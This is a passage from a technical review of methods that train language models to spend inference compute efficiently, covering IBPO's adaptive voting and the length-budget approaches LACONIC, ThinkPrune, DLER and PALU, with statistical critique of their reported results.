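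The estimated margin also has a source of bias that more samples would not remove. Because the model decides whether to continue after writing its first solution, extended responses may begin with worse solutions than regular ones. Suppose the first solution to a query is right half the time, and the model stops after three-quarters of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. Its regular responses are then right 75% of the time, while only 25% of its extended responses began with a right solution. If voting raises the accuracy of the extended responses to 60%, a gain of 35 percentage points, the estimated margin is still 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15.

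IBPO would then train the model to stop after one solution on this query. If the model learned to do this every time, its accuracy would fall from 67.5% to 50%. How much this happens in practice depends on how well the model can recognise its own bad solutions. An experimenter could avoid the bias by choosing the kind of response at random when estimating margins, for example by forcing the model to stop or continue after the first solution.

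### Small batches and pooling

IBPO applies the cap to every batch, although the budget only limits the average over all queries. Whether a query in a small batch gets an extended response therefore depends heavily on the other queries in that batch. Suppose a quarter of all queries should get an extended response and the cap is 25%, so the budget is just large enough overall. A batch of four has room for one extended response, but some batches contain two or three of these queries and others contain none. On average, only 68% of the queries that should get an extended response do. The figure rises to 83% in batches of 16 and 94% in batches of 128.

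Yu and colleagues address this by pooling several batches before running the integer program. They keep the model fixed while collecting queries and responses, and the solver then makes one selection for the whole pool. In the experiments, each of eight machines handled four queries at a time, and IBPO pooled four such batches. The pool therefore held 16 queries if each machine solved its own problem, or 128 if all eight solved one together. They report the solver's running time as an average over parallel processes, which suggests that each machine solved its own.

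Large integer programs can be very hard to solve, but 16 queries with eight responses each need only 128 yes-or-no variables. The solver added negligible time to training.

Pooling queries makes the cap fairer but leaves each margin as noisy as before, since every query still has eight responses. The algorithm can also pool several rounds of responses to the same queries, which would improve the estimates, but Yu and colleagues used only one round. Halving the standard deviation of the margins would take four times as many responses, or 32 per query, and generating responses takes far more compute than running the solver.

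### Queries with no correct response

A query can affect training only if at least one of its sampled responses is correct. If the model answers a query correctly 5% of the time, eight responses have a 34% chance of including a correct one. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 8%. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that GRPO needs an average of 100 responses to get any training signal from a query with a 1% success rate, and 229 to have a 90% chance of getting one. In its experiments, about 20% of prompts still produced only wrong responses late in training.

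A query that the model cannot solve with either a regular or an extended response has a margin of zero, so it should get a regular response. IBPO never teaches this directly, because such a query yields no correct response to pick. The model has to generalise from queries that it sometimes solves, and the hardest of those are often the ones where extended responses help most. It may therefore learn to waste extended responses on queries it cannot solve. The cap in the integer program does not prevent this, since it counts only picked responses. In the experiments, the extended share of all sampled responses did stay within the cap during training, but that does not show how often unsolvable queries got extended responses.

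A possible fix, drawn from CGPO, is to fall back on a stored correct answer when all eight samples are wrong. This would give the model an example of a short response to a query it cannot solve. The dataset that Yu and colleagues used for IBPO contains a correct single-solution answer to every training query. They used these answers in the earlier fine-tuning, but the reinforcement-learning stage uses only the queries and their known final answers.

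Switching to GRPO would let the model learn from its wrong responses as well as its right ones, but whether that improves accuracy is disputed. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, and GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8 to 11 percentage points. Most of GRPO's gain over the starting model came from hard problems. Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds, with new responses from the updated model, closed about 30% of the gap on one set of prompts. IBPO samples new responses at every step, so its disadvantage against GRPO may be smaller. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports results close to the state of the art from an improved method that trains only on correct responses, and attributes most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong.

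GRPO with a 0/1 reward would not solve the problem of hopeless queries, because it gives every response a weight of zero when all of them are wrong. Adding a length penalty to the reward would teach the model to keep its failures short, since the shortest wrong response would score highest. But it would discourage long attempts at queries that the model can occasionally solve. If the model solves a query 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong on 66% of visits, and the query then looks just like a hopeless one.

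## What the IBPO experiments show against voting

Yu and colleagues used IBPO to train three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,795 prompts, with extended responses capped at 25%, 50% and 75% of all responses. On MATH500, each version scored 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than a random mixture of single answers and votes that used the same average compute. Those differences are no larger than the sampling error on 500 questions, and the experiments don't include adaptive stopping, the strongest alternative that requires no training.

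### A vote inside one response

When the 50% model was asked to find arcsin(−1/2), it wrote five solutions, with the answers −π/3, −π/6, 5π/3, −π/6 and −π/6. The response ended with the third −π/6, which is correct. On an easier question, about the values of a simple function at three points, the model wrote one solution and stopped.

Yu and colleagues call each solution a trial. A model does sequential voting if it follows the format on every query, and adaptive sequential voting if it chooses between a vote and a single trial.

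The first IBPO experiment compared sequential voting with ordinary majority voting, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not trained to follow instructions. The model was fine-tuned to answer in either format, so both methods drew on the same mathematical ability. Sequential voting was nearly ten points more accurate at equal numbers of responses, but the two methods performed about the same at equal numbers of tokens.

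The equal accuracy per token is a little surprising, because the fine-tuning examples contained information that isn't available in ordinary voting. When no answer appeared three times in eight trials, the program that built the examples used the answer key to pick a correct trial as the winner. A model could in principle learn from this to spot the right answer when the count is indecisive, but the equal accuracy suggests that it learned little of this.

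Sequential voting is also slower because its trials can't run in parallel, so it has no built-in advantage over ordinary voting. If IBPO does better with the same amount of compute, that is most likely because it votes on the right queries.

### Gains and costs at three caps

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 51.3% on MATH500 with one solution per question. A version fine-tuned to vote on every question scored 56.8%, using 5.67 trials on average. Mixing the two at random gives a straight line between those points, so the gain at an average cost of c trials is

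5.54 · (c − 1) / (5.67 − 1)

or about 1.19 percentage points for each extra trial. The table compares this line with the results of Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Trials per response | Gain over Llama | Gain on the line at that cost | Lead over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always voting | 56.8 | 5.67 | 5.54 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive voting before IBPO | 55.6 | 5.74 | 4.43 | 5.6 | −1.2 |
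| IBPO, 25% cap | 54.2 | 2.24 | 2.94 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| IBPO, 50% cap | 55.4 | 2.16 | 4.14 | 1.4 | +2.8 |
| IBPO, 75% cap | 57.0 | 4.32 | 5.74 | 3.9 | +1.8 |

All three IBPO models lie above the line that Yu and colleagues treat as a fair proxy for ordinary voting. On their chart, the line shows gains about equal to those of majority voting, or slightly larger.

The IBPO paper describes the gains of the 50% and 75% models as about twice those of self-consistency at the same budgets. Measured against the line, the 50% model gained three times as much as self-consistency and the 75% model 1.5 times as much, so "twice" is a reasonable average of two rather different results. The ratio also makes a small difference sound large. The 50% model's gain was 2.8 points more than self-consistency's, or 14 questions out of 500.

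The choice of baseline matters a great deal at around two trials per query, because a plain vote of two samples is no more accurate than one sample. Almost any method would look good in comparison. The line is a tougher baseline because it represents giving some queries one trial and others a full vote.

IBPO improved most clearly on the model it started from, which used more trials than the model that always voted and was less accurate. After training with a 50% cap, the model used 62% fewer trials than the starting model, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the starting model's.

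Yu and colleagues also list results for methods in which a model corrects its own work. One of these, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its first answer. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 4.4 points with two turns, close to the 50% model's gain of 4.14 points with 2.16 trials. The underlying models are different, though, and Yu and colleagues say they don't intend the comparison as a ranking.

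### Which queries got a vote

The models voted more often on harder problems. With the 25% cap, only 2% of Level 1 problems (one of the 43 in MATH500) got a voting response, while Levels 4 and 5 got the largest shares. The pattern was weaker in the model with the 50% cap.

Before IBPO, the model voted on nearly every problem despite the instruction to make one attempt at easy ones, so the training changed its behaviour. But difficulty only roughly predicts where voting helps.

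The costs give some idea of how well the 50% model chose. If v is the share of queries that got a vote, and a vote takes 5.67 trials on average, then

1 + 4.67v = 2.16

and v is about 25%, half of what the cap allowed. The estimate depends on the length of the votes. If the chosen queries were hard ones that needed seven trials each, the share would be 19%. If every vote ended after the minimum of three trials, it would be 58%.

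Suppose the model voted on 25% of the queries and the whole gain came from choosing the right ones. Voting would then have raised accuracy by about 17 points on those queries and only about 2 points on the rest, compared with an average of 5.5 points when the model votes on everything. Selection this strong is believable because the model's choice of whether to continue can depend on its first solution.

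By the same calculation, the 25% model voted on about 27% of queries and the 75% model on about 71%. The 25% and 50% models therefore used almost the same amount of compute despite their different caps. The 50% model was 1.2 points more accurate, a difference of six questions, but its looser cap can't explain that gain if the model did not use the extra compute it was allowed.

### Best and last checkpoints

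The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Yu and colleagues evaluated the models on MATH500 throughout training, so the same questions were used to choose the checkpoints and to score them. An upward bias of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example with ten checkpoints, would account for the 25% model's entire lead over the line and more than half of the 50% model's.

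Yu and colleagues also report results for the last checkpoints, which nobody chose for their scores. The 25% and 50% models were still above the line at those checkpoints, which is better evidence for IBPO than the headline figures.

By the end of training, the 75% model voted on almost every MATH500 question, and its accuracy was on the line, no longer above it. During training, all three models kept to their caps almost exactly. Yu and colleagues accept the 75% model's result as a failure and attribute it to distribution shift, meaning that the test questions differed from the training questions. They suggest that a larger training set would help, since about 10,000 prompts is relatively few.

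The makeup of the fine-tuning data suggests a more specific cause. The 500 voting examples came from MATH training problems on which 32 samples had produced between four and eight different answers. The 10,795 examples with one solution came from another collection. MATH500 belongs to the same family as the voting examples, so the model may have learned to vote on anything that looks like a MATH problem. That would explain why the adaptive model averaged 5.74 trials on MATH500 before IBPO, even though 96% of its fine-tuning examples had a single solution.

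IBPO then trained the model only on prompts from the second collection. If this explanation is right, more of those prompts would not help, but adding MATH training problems to the reinforcement-learning stage might. Rerunning the 75% experiment with a mixed training set would test this explanation.

Whatever the cause, an operator can't rely on the cap to control costs when traffic changes. If votes average 5.67 trials, a 75% cap should lead to about 4.5 trials per query, but a model that votes on every query uses 26% more. The operator would need to measure how often the model votes on real queries and adjust the cap.

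### Better allocation or better mathematics

IBPO could also have raised accuracy by making the model better at mathematics. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the original Llama on the same prompts with CGPO, the method that IBPO extends, using ordinary single-solution responses. Accuracy on MATH500 improved little, so training on these prompts probably didn't make the model much better at mathematics.

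The control is an imperfect comparison because it started from the original Llama, while IBPO started from a model with additional fine-tuning on voting. The control model also never votes, so it can't rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning improved the votes themselves, for instance by making the trials more varied or the choice between tied answers more accurate.

The failed 75% checkpoint voted on almost everything, so it had hardly any opportunity to allocate compute well. If IBPO had improved the model's mathematics or its voting, this checkpoint should have beaten the model that learned to vote from fine-tuning alone. Instead it landed on the line, which at that end represents that model's performance. This supports the view that the leads at lower caps came from allocation, although it is only one score from one training run.

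A more direct test would compare each IBPO model with a random mixture of its own single answers and votes, but the experiments do not include one. The data from such a test would also give the margin on each question and show whether the model voted where voting helped.

### How much 500 questions can settle

For a score of 55% on 500 questions, the standard error is

√(0.55 · 0.45 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

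and the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points. The score of every fine-tuned model in the table is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each model had answered each question once. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

The interval for a difference between two methods on the same questions is about ±3 points, by the earlier estimate from Mirzaei's paired comparisons. The 50% and 75% models gain 4.1 and 5.7 points over a single response from Llama, so they probably are more accurate. But the 25%, 50% and 75% models lead the line by 1.5, 2.8 and 1.8 points, and none of these leads is clearly different from zero, even before allowing for the choice of the best checkpoints.

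All three leads are positive, which is some evidence for IBPO, but weaker evidence than three separate experiments would give, because the models share a starting point, a set of test questions and the two endpoints of the line. If the always-voting model had scored 2.2 points higher, well within its error, the line would rise by 1.6 points at the 75% model's level of compute and almost erase that model's lead. The 50% model's lead would shrink by only about half a point, since the line at that level of compute depends mostly on the original Llama.

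MATH500 is a sample from a test set of 5,000 problems. Running the models on all 5,000 would narrow the confidence interval for a difference in accuracy to about ±1 point, enough to confirm or refute a lead of 2 or 3 points.

### The missing comparison with adaptive stopping

Yu and colleagues cite Adaptive-Consistency and difficulty-adaptive self-consistency as heuristic ways of saving tokens, but they do not test IBPO against either in the February 2025 version of their paper. They compare it with plain majority voting and with the line, neither of which accounts for how hard a query is.

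Even a simple stopping rule would reduce IBPO's lead. The rule takes two samples and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it takes a third and returns the majority answer, choosing at random if all three differ. This always gives the same result as a vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If two samples from Llama disagree on half the questions, the rule uses 2.5 samples per question on average instead of three.

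If ordinary voting follows the line, a vote of three would gain about 2.4 points. Applying the rule to a random 77% of queries, and taking one sample for the rest, would average 2.16 samples and gain 1.8 points. Even with the queries chosen at random, this would reduce the 50% model's lead from 2.8 points to 2.3. The same calculation for the 25% model would reduce its lead from 1.5 points to 1.0.

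Better rules exist for deciding how many samples each query gets. Difficulty-adaptive self-consistency gives easy queries a single sample, which matters at budgets this small. Kim and colleagues go further, with a decision rule nearly the same as IBPO's. Their method measures the model's confidence in its first response and draws more samples only if that confidence is too low. It then gives more confident responses more weight in the vote. Across five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, it was more accurate than earlier adaptive sampling methods for the same compute. Blend-ASC, from Feng and colleagues, is the closest match to IBPO's shared budget because it moves samples between queries as the votes come in.

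Adaptive-Consistency checks the votes after each sample but, as *ConSol* (2025) points out, does not correct for the repeated checks. Each extra check makes it more likely to stop too early because one answer is ahead by chance. *ConSol* instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method designed for data that arrive one item at a time. Testing IBPO only against Adaptive-Consistency could therefore make IBPO look better than it is.

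IBPO's savings at inference must also make up for the compute used in training. Reaching the 50% model's accuracy along the line would take about 4.5 trials per query, so at face value the model saves 2.3 trials per query. If each of the 240 training steps covered 128 queries, the model wrote about 246,000 responses during reinforcement learning, or some 800,000 trials at a 50% voting rate. Building the voting examples took another 240,000 trials, 32 for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The operator would need to answer roughly 450,000 queries to make up for these trials, without counting the computation for updating the parameters. The number of queries would double if IBPO were compared with an untrained rule that already saved half as much.

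Yu and colleagues report the same headline gains in the conference version, which appeared at ICML in July 2025, and again claim that these gains are about twice those of self-consistency. There appears to be no independent replication.

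## Reinforcement learning with a cap on average tokens

IBPO caps the share of long answers but not their length, so its token use still depends on how long those answers are. Other methods limit tokens directly. They start from reasoning models, which often generate thousands of tokens per query, and aim to cut that number without losing accuracy.

### A fixed penalty on length

The simplest approach is the length penalty that IBPO does without. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong response a reward of 0 and a correct one

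1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the correct responses to the same query. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant below 1 that the designer chooses. A correct response of any length therefore scores higher than a wrong one.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

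| α | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 | 92.6 | 4,044 | 93.3 | 13,173 | 55.7 |
| 0 | 1,346 | 93.6 | 3,340 | 92.7 | 11,725 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 813 | 91.7 | 2,824 | 92.1 | 10,893 | 51.3 |
| 0.2 | 249 | 88.9 | 1,978 | 88.3 | 9,209 | 53.3 |
| 0.4 | 106 | 82.3 | 1,719 | 83.3 | 9,832 | 51.3 |

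A designer cannot predict from α how many tokens the trained model will use. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut token use by 30% on MATH500 and 69% on GSM8K, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 made the AIME responses longer. A designer with a token target has to train several models with different values of α and see which one comes closest.

The penalty for an extra token also differs between queries. Near the mean length, one more token raises the penalty by α divided by four times the standard deviation of correct responses' lengths. If that standard deviation is 200 tokens on an easy query and 4,000 on a hard one, the increase is 20 times as large on the easy query. The best division of a shared budget applies the same penalty per token to every query, so this method can shorten responses to easy queries too much. It also ignores the length of wrong responses, so it doesn't directly train a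 model to stop sooner on queries it can't solve.

Arora and Zanette found that the penalty works badly with GRPO, which divides each response's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When every response to a query is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels α. For example, if the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response gets a weight of √3 whatever α is. Length and accuracy both fell sharply during training with the division, so they left it out.

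### A hard limit during training

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a token limit instead of a gradual penalty. It cuts off each training response at the limit and gives no reward if the response has not reached its answer. The limit drops from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, the researchers consider the checkpoints whose accuracy on older AIME problems is within a relative 10% of the original model's, and keep the one with the shortest responses.

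Average response length over four benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B's average fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, but its accuracy dropped by 3.2 points. The limit applies only during training. In testing, the smaller model's AIME responses averaged 5,631 tokens, nearly three times the final limit, so an operator can't predict the model's token use from the limit.

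### A penalty that follows the budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, start from the average budget itself. They maximise the expected reward subject to a mean response length of at most B tokens, and let training find the price λ. A response of length L with a 0/1 task reward r scores

r − λ · max((L − B)/B, 0)

A response of up to B tokens pays nothing, and one of 2B tokens pays λ. The model trains on these scores with GRPO. After each batch, a program compares the batch's mean length L̄ with the budget and updates the price:

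λ ← λ + η · (L̄/B − 1)

Here η is a small step size. With η at 0.002, a batch that averages twice the budget raises λ by 0.002, and a batch 10% under budget lowers it by 0.0002. The program keeps λ between zero and a ceiling Λ. When λ is zero, the update is ordinary GRPO.

The ceiling keeps a long correct answer above a short wrong one. A correct response scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B, while a wrong response within the budget scores 0. If L_max is the longest response that training allows, the correct one stays ahead as long as λ is below

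Λ = B / (L_max − B)

With B at 2,000 and L_max at 4,000, the ceiling is 1.

This protects a correct response after the model has written it, but the model has to start a long attempt before it is clear whether the attempt will succeed. Suppose it solves a hard query 20% of the time with 4,000 tokens and never with 2,000. At λ = 0.3, long attempts score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average and short failures score 0. Training then favours short failures, even though λ is far below the ceiling. Giving up is the right choice if 0.3 is the true shadow price, because those tokens would gain more reward on other queries.

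Adjusting λ during training worked better than fixing it. With B at 1,000, LACONIC averaged 47.1% over four mathematics benchmarks with 1,643 tokens per response. A fixed λ of 0.01 gave 45.6% with 2,897 tokens, and 0.05 gave 41.5% with 1,528. If λ settles at some value, a fixed penalty of that size has the same optimum in theory, so the advantage must come from finding that value or from reaching it gradually while the model adapts.

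### What the clipping costs

The Lagrangian of the budget problem uses the linear cost (L − B)/B, without the maximum, so shortening a response raises its reward even when it is already well within the budget. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with this cost, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens before the model recovered. Setting the cost to zero below B, which they call clipping, prevented this collapse.

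GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the cause. When all responses to a query are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division gives the shortest response a large positive weight however small λ is. The linear cost might be stable without that division, as Arora and Zanette's fixed penalty was.

One drawback of clipping is that it removes any reason to save tokens on easy queries. In an invented example, half the queries are easy, half are hard, and B is 2,000. The model answers an easy query correctly 95% of the time with 1,500 tokens and 94% with 500. It answers a hard query correctly 60% of the time with 3,500 tokens and 20% with 2,000.

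| Cost used in training | Tokens per easy query | Tokens per hard query | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 0.775 |
| Linear | 500 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 0.770 |
| Clipped | 1,500 | 3,500 a third of the time, otherwise 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.642 |

The best plan cuts each easy query from 1,500 tokens to 500 with almost no loss. With a linear penalty, any λ between 0.02 and 0.53 produces this plan. Clipping the penalty works against the purpose of an average budget, because an easy query then incurs no penalty at either length. It keeps its 1,500 tokens, and λ rises until the hard queries use fewer tokens.

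The penalty can also persist after it is no longer needed, because λ falls slowly once the average drops below B. With η at 0.002 and batches 10% under budget, λ falls by only 0.06 over 300 steps, the length of the main training run. Until λ reaches zero, every response over B loses some reward even though the average is below B.

### A guarantee that permits a large loss

Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy clipping can cost. The final policy maximises reward minus λ times the clipped cost, so the best policy within the budget can't score higher on that measure. It can therefore earn more reward only by as much as the penalty it would pay, which is λ times its average clipped cost. The ceiling limits λ to B/(L_max − B), and any policy that meets the budget has an average clipped cost of at most (L_max − B)/L_max. Multiplying the two gives

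loss ≤ B / L_max

With the experiment's settings of 2,000 and about 4,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.5. If the best policy answered 80% of queries correctly, LACONIC could answer 30% correctly and still satisfy the theorem. The example above loses 0.13, well within the limit.

The paper calls this bound conservative and notes that it tightens when L_max is much larger than B. But raising L_max also lowers the ceiling. With L_max at 32,000 tokens, the bound is 0.06 and the ceiling is 0.07. That ceiling may be too low to hold the model to its budget, and the theorem assumes that it is high enough. The convergence proof also assumes that average length changes continuously with λ, but in the example it jumps at λ = 0.53, when the hard queries switch from one length to the other.

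The intermediate bound, λ times the average clipped cost, is more useful because it implies that a run ending with λ close to zero lost very little to clipping.

### Results on DeepScaleR-1.5B

The main experiment set B to 2,000 tokens and used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model already trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The macro-average in the table is the plain mean over AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva (university-level problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). L1-Max is a model trained to stay within a length stated in its prompt.

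| Method | Macro pass@1 (%) | Macro tokens | MATH pass@1 (%) | MATH tokens | AIME pass@1 (%) | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.06 | 5,176 | 85.92 | 3,019 | 38.75 | 8,140 |
| GRPO, no length cost | 48.40 | 3,484 | 85.28 | 1,767 | 29.58 | 6,122 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.19 | 3,277 | 82.01 | 1,585 | 32.71 | 6,440 |
| L1-Max | 45.42 | 2,231 | 83.45 | 1,912 | 25.12 | 2,979 |
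| ThinkPrune | 49.71 | 2,819 | 84.22 | 1,802 | 35.00 | 4,598 |
| LACONIC | 50.28 | 2,462 | 85.61 | 1,556 | 34.79 | 3,976 |

LACONIC used 52% fewer tokens than the starting model and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. L1-Max used slightly fewer tokens than LACONIC but was 4.9 points less accurate. ThinkPrune was only 0.6 points less accurate than LACONIC and used 15% more tokens. That accuracy gap could easily be noise, since lowering B from 2,000 to 1,750 changed LACONIC's score by 1.2 points while saving only 52 tokens.

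Accuracy also changed more on some benchmarks than the macro-average suggests. It fell by 4.0 points on AIME and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, but a gain of 4.1 points on Minerva offset most of that. Excluding Minerva, the average loss over the other three benchmarks was 2.4 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its drop amounts to little more than one problem.

GRPO with the same 4,000-token cap on training responses, but no length penalty, produced 62% of the saving. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar effect with a 4,096-token cap, and even shorter responses when a length penalty was added. A length-control method should therefore have to beat the same training without length control, as well as the starting model. LACONIC does, scoring 1.9 points higher and using about 1,000 fewer tokens.

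As with IBPO, a model that meets the budget in training may exceed it on new queries. In testing, the model averaged 2,462 tokens, 23% above B, and on AIME it used almost twice B.

The score fell more on a stronger model with a tighter budget. Qwen3-8B, trained with B set to 1,000, scored 52.2% with 1,096 tokens, compared with 55.0% and 2,042 tokens after plain GRPO.

### The penalty or the optimiser

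Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the form of the penalty matters less than the training algorithm around it. They use a plain limit of 4,000 tokens, like ThinkPrune's first stage, and change GRPO in three ways:

- They divide the weights by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch instead of over one query's responses.
- They allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, such as the "Wait" or "Alternatively" that opens a new line of reasoning.
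- They discard queries whose 16 responses all get the same reward, and draw others in their place. Early in training, all 16 responses got zero on nearly half the queries, mostly because they ran over the limit.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average length over five benchmarks fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and accuracy rose on all five. Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried three more complex penalties with the same training recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model. Each gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and length, and none improved on it.

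None of those penalties adjusted λ to a budget, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from LACONIC's update. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same dataset. LACONIC reached 24.2% on AIME with 5,140 tokens, and DLER reached 34.4% with 3,551. On MATH, both used about 1,640 tokens, and DLER scored 5 points higher. The amount of training and the evaluation details may differ, but the gap is much larger than the one between LACONIC and ThinkPrune. Improving the optimiser would probably help more than refining the penalty.

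A second version of DLER sets the token limit by each query's difficulty. Queries that the model answers correctly at least half the time get 2,000 tokens, and the rest get 4,000. This cut the small model's average response length by a further 15% with almost no change in accuracy.

### Minimum length with an accuracy floor

The problem can also run the other way, with accuracy fixed and length as the thing to minimise. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, take this approach in a method called performance-aware length updating (PALU). For each query x, they look for the smallest token limit L that satisfies

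R(x, L) ≥ C

where R is the model's accuracy on x under that limit and C is a floor, set at 0.8.

A full Lagrangian method would adjust a multiplier for this constraint in small steps. PALU uses a much cruder rule. Every query starts with a limit of 16,000 tokens. If the model met the floor of at least seven correct responses out of eight on its last visit to the query, the limit drops; otherwise, it returns to 16,000. Each drop equals the gap between the longest correct response and, in the main experiment, the median one. If those are 6,000 and 3,500 tokens long, the limit drops by 2,500. Zhu and Li describe a related but gentler method from Su and Cardie, which keeps a length penalty but adjusts its size to the model's current accuracy.

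The budget problem and the floor problem have the same solutions when both constraints apply to averages and a slightly larger budget would still raise accuracy. Let A be the best average accuracy that any policy can reach with an average of B tokens per query. A policy that reaches A with B tokens also solves the floor problem, because no policy can reach A with fewer. If one did, the leftover tokens could raise accuracy above A, which contradicts the definition of A. The two multipliers are reciprocals, because one measures accuracy per token and the other measures tokens per unit of accuracy.

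The problems differ once extra tokens stop helping. If accuracy levels off at 4,000 tokens and the budget is 5,000, both amounts solve the budget problem, but only 4,000 solves the floor problem.

PALU's problem differs from the shared-budget one because its floor applies to each query separately. Consider the three queries from the earlier voting examples, with a floor of 0.8. The query with a single-sample accuracy of 0.9 needs one sample, the 0.6 query needs 17, and no number of votes is enough for the 0.3 query. When the floor is unreachable, PALU restores the largest limit, so queries that the model can't solve can use the most tokens, whereas a shared budget would give them the fewest.

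On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PALU raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut tokens from 10,280 to 3,537. Much of the accuracy gain may come from the reinforcement learning itself, since this model had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had room to improve.

### Learned allocation or shorter answers everywhere

LACONIC cut DeepScaleR's responses by 51% on AIME and by 48% on MATH. AIME responses were 2.7 times as long as MATH responses before training and 2.6 times as long afterwards. The model still uses more tokens on hard problems, as it did before training, but at this level of detail LACONIC appears to have shortened responses uniformly.

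Compared with GRPO under the same cap, LACONIC used 35% fewer tokens on AIME and 12% fewer on MATH. Clipping should save more on AIME, the harder benchmark, because the average MATH response was already within 2,000 tokens. AIME accuracy was still 5.2 points higher than with GRPO, so the shorter responses did no visible harm to accuracy there.

The other methods changed the proportions in different directions. All the rows in this table start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though each paper evaluated it separately.

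| Method | MATH tokens, before and after | AIME tokens, before and after | AIME ÷ MATH, before and after | Change in AIME accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, α = 0.1 | 5,310 → 2,692 | 16,067 → 11,570 | 3.0 → 4.3 | 0.0 |
| ThinkPrune | 5,560 → 1,938 | 15,484 → 5,631 | 2.8 → 2.9 | −2.3 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 5,340 → 1,636 | 15,218 → 5,140 | 2.8 → 3.1 | −5.8 |
| DLER | 5,500 → 1,652 | 16,916 → 3,551 | 3.1 → 2.1 | +4.6 |
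| PALU | 5,534 → 1,502 | 16,590 → 7,132 | 3.0 → 4.7 | +11.5 |

The fixed penalty and PALU shifted the balance of tokens towards hard problems, as their designs would suggest. DLER shifted it towards easy problems and still gained accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues found a likely reason in the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME responses, where most of the saving came from attempts that had been failing anyway. After training, the average number of reasoning steps fell from 736 to 131 in wrong responses and from 245 to 108 in correct ones.

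Average length on a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to allocate compute, because shortening failed responses lowers the average in the same way as shortening successful ones. A better test would shorten every response to the same fraction of its original length, with the fraction chosen to match the trained model's total tokens, and then compare accuracy with the trained model's on each query.

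### The missing comparison with voting

None of these five methods was published with a comparison against majority voting at equal compute. In the closest experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues drew many samples in parallel on AIME but scored them by pass@K instead of majority vote.

Even on that measure, the result depends on whether compute is counted in tokens or seconds. Four samples from the original 7-billion-parameter model use about 53,000 tokens per problem, roughly the same as 16 from the DLER version. The original reached 77.8% and DLER 75.2%, a difference of less than one problem, but DLER finished in 34 seconds, compared with 144 for the original. DLER can draw four samples with the tokens the original uses for one response. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 66.7%, compared with 55.4% for the original's single response.

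When a method uses less compute than one sample from the original model, the natural untrained baseline is cutting that model's responses off early, rather than voting. Training does clearly better. Arora and Zanette got 88.6% on MATH500 with an average of 3,321 tokens by limiting the original 7-billion-parameter model to 8,000 tokens, and 92.1% with an average of 2,824 by training with their penalty at α = 0.1. Hou and colleagues made models stop reasoning and answer at a set length, and their small trained model matched the original's MATH500 accuracy with about half the thinking tokens.

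Three samples from the shortened 7-billion-parameter DLER model use about 7,200 tokens in total on average, fewer than the 7,747 the original model uses for one response. An operator with enough token budget for the original model could therefore take a vote over three samples from the shortened one, but the benefit of doing so has not yet been measured.

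## Training a model to follow or choose a budget for each query

LACONIC and IBPO each train a model for one budget, so changing the budget requires retraining. A more flexible model could follow a budget it is given, or choose how much compute to use on each query. If it follows a given budget, the operator still needs a separate rule for dividing the total among queries. That rule is unnecessary if the model chooses, but the model may then use more compute in total than the operator wants.

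### Obeying a length stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to hit a requested length. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training query, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. A response of length L to a request for n tokens earns

1[correct] − α · |n − L|

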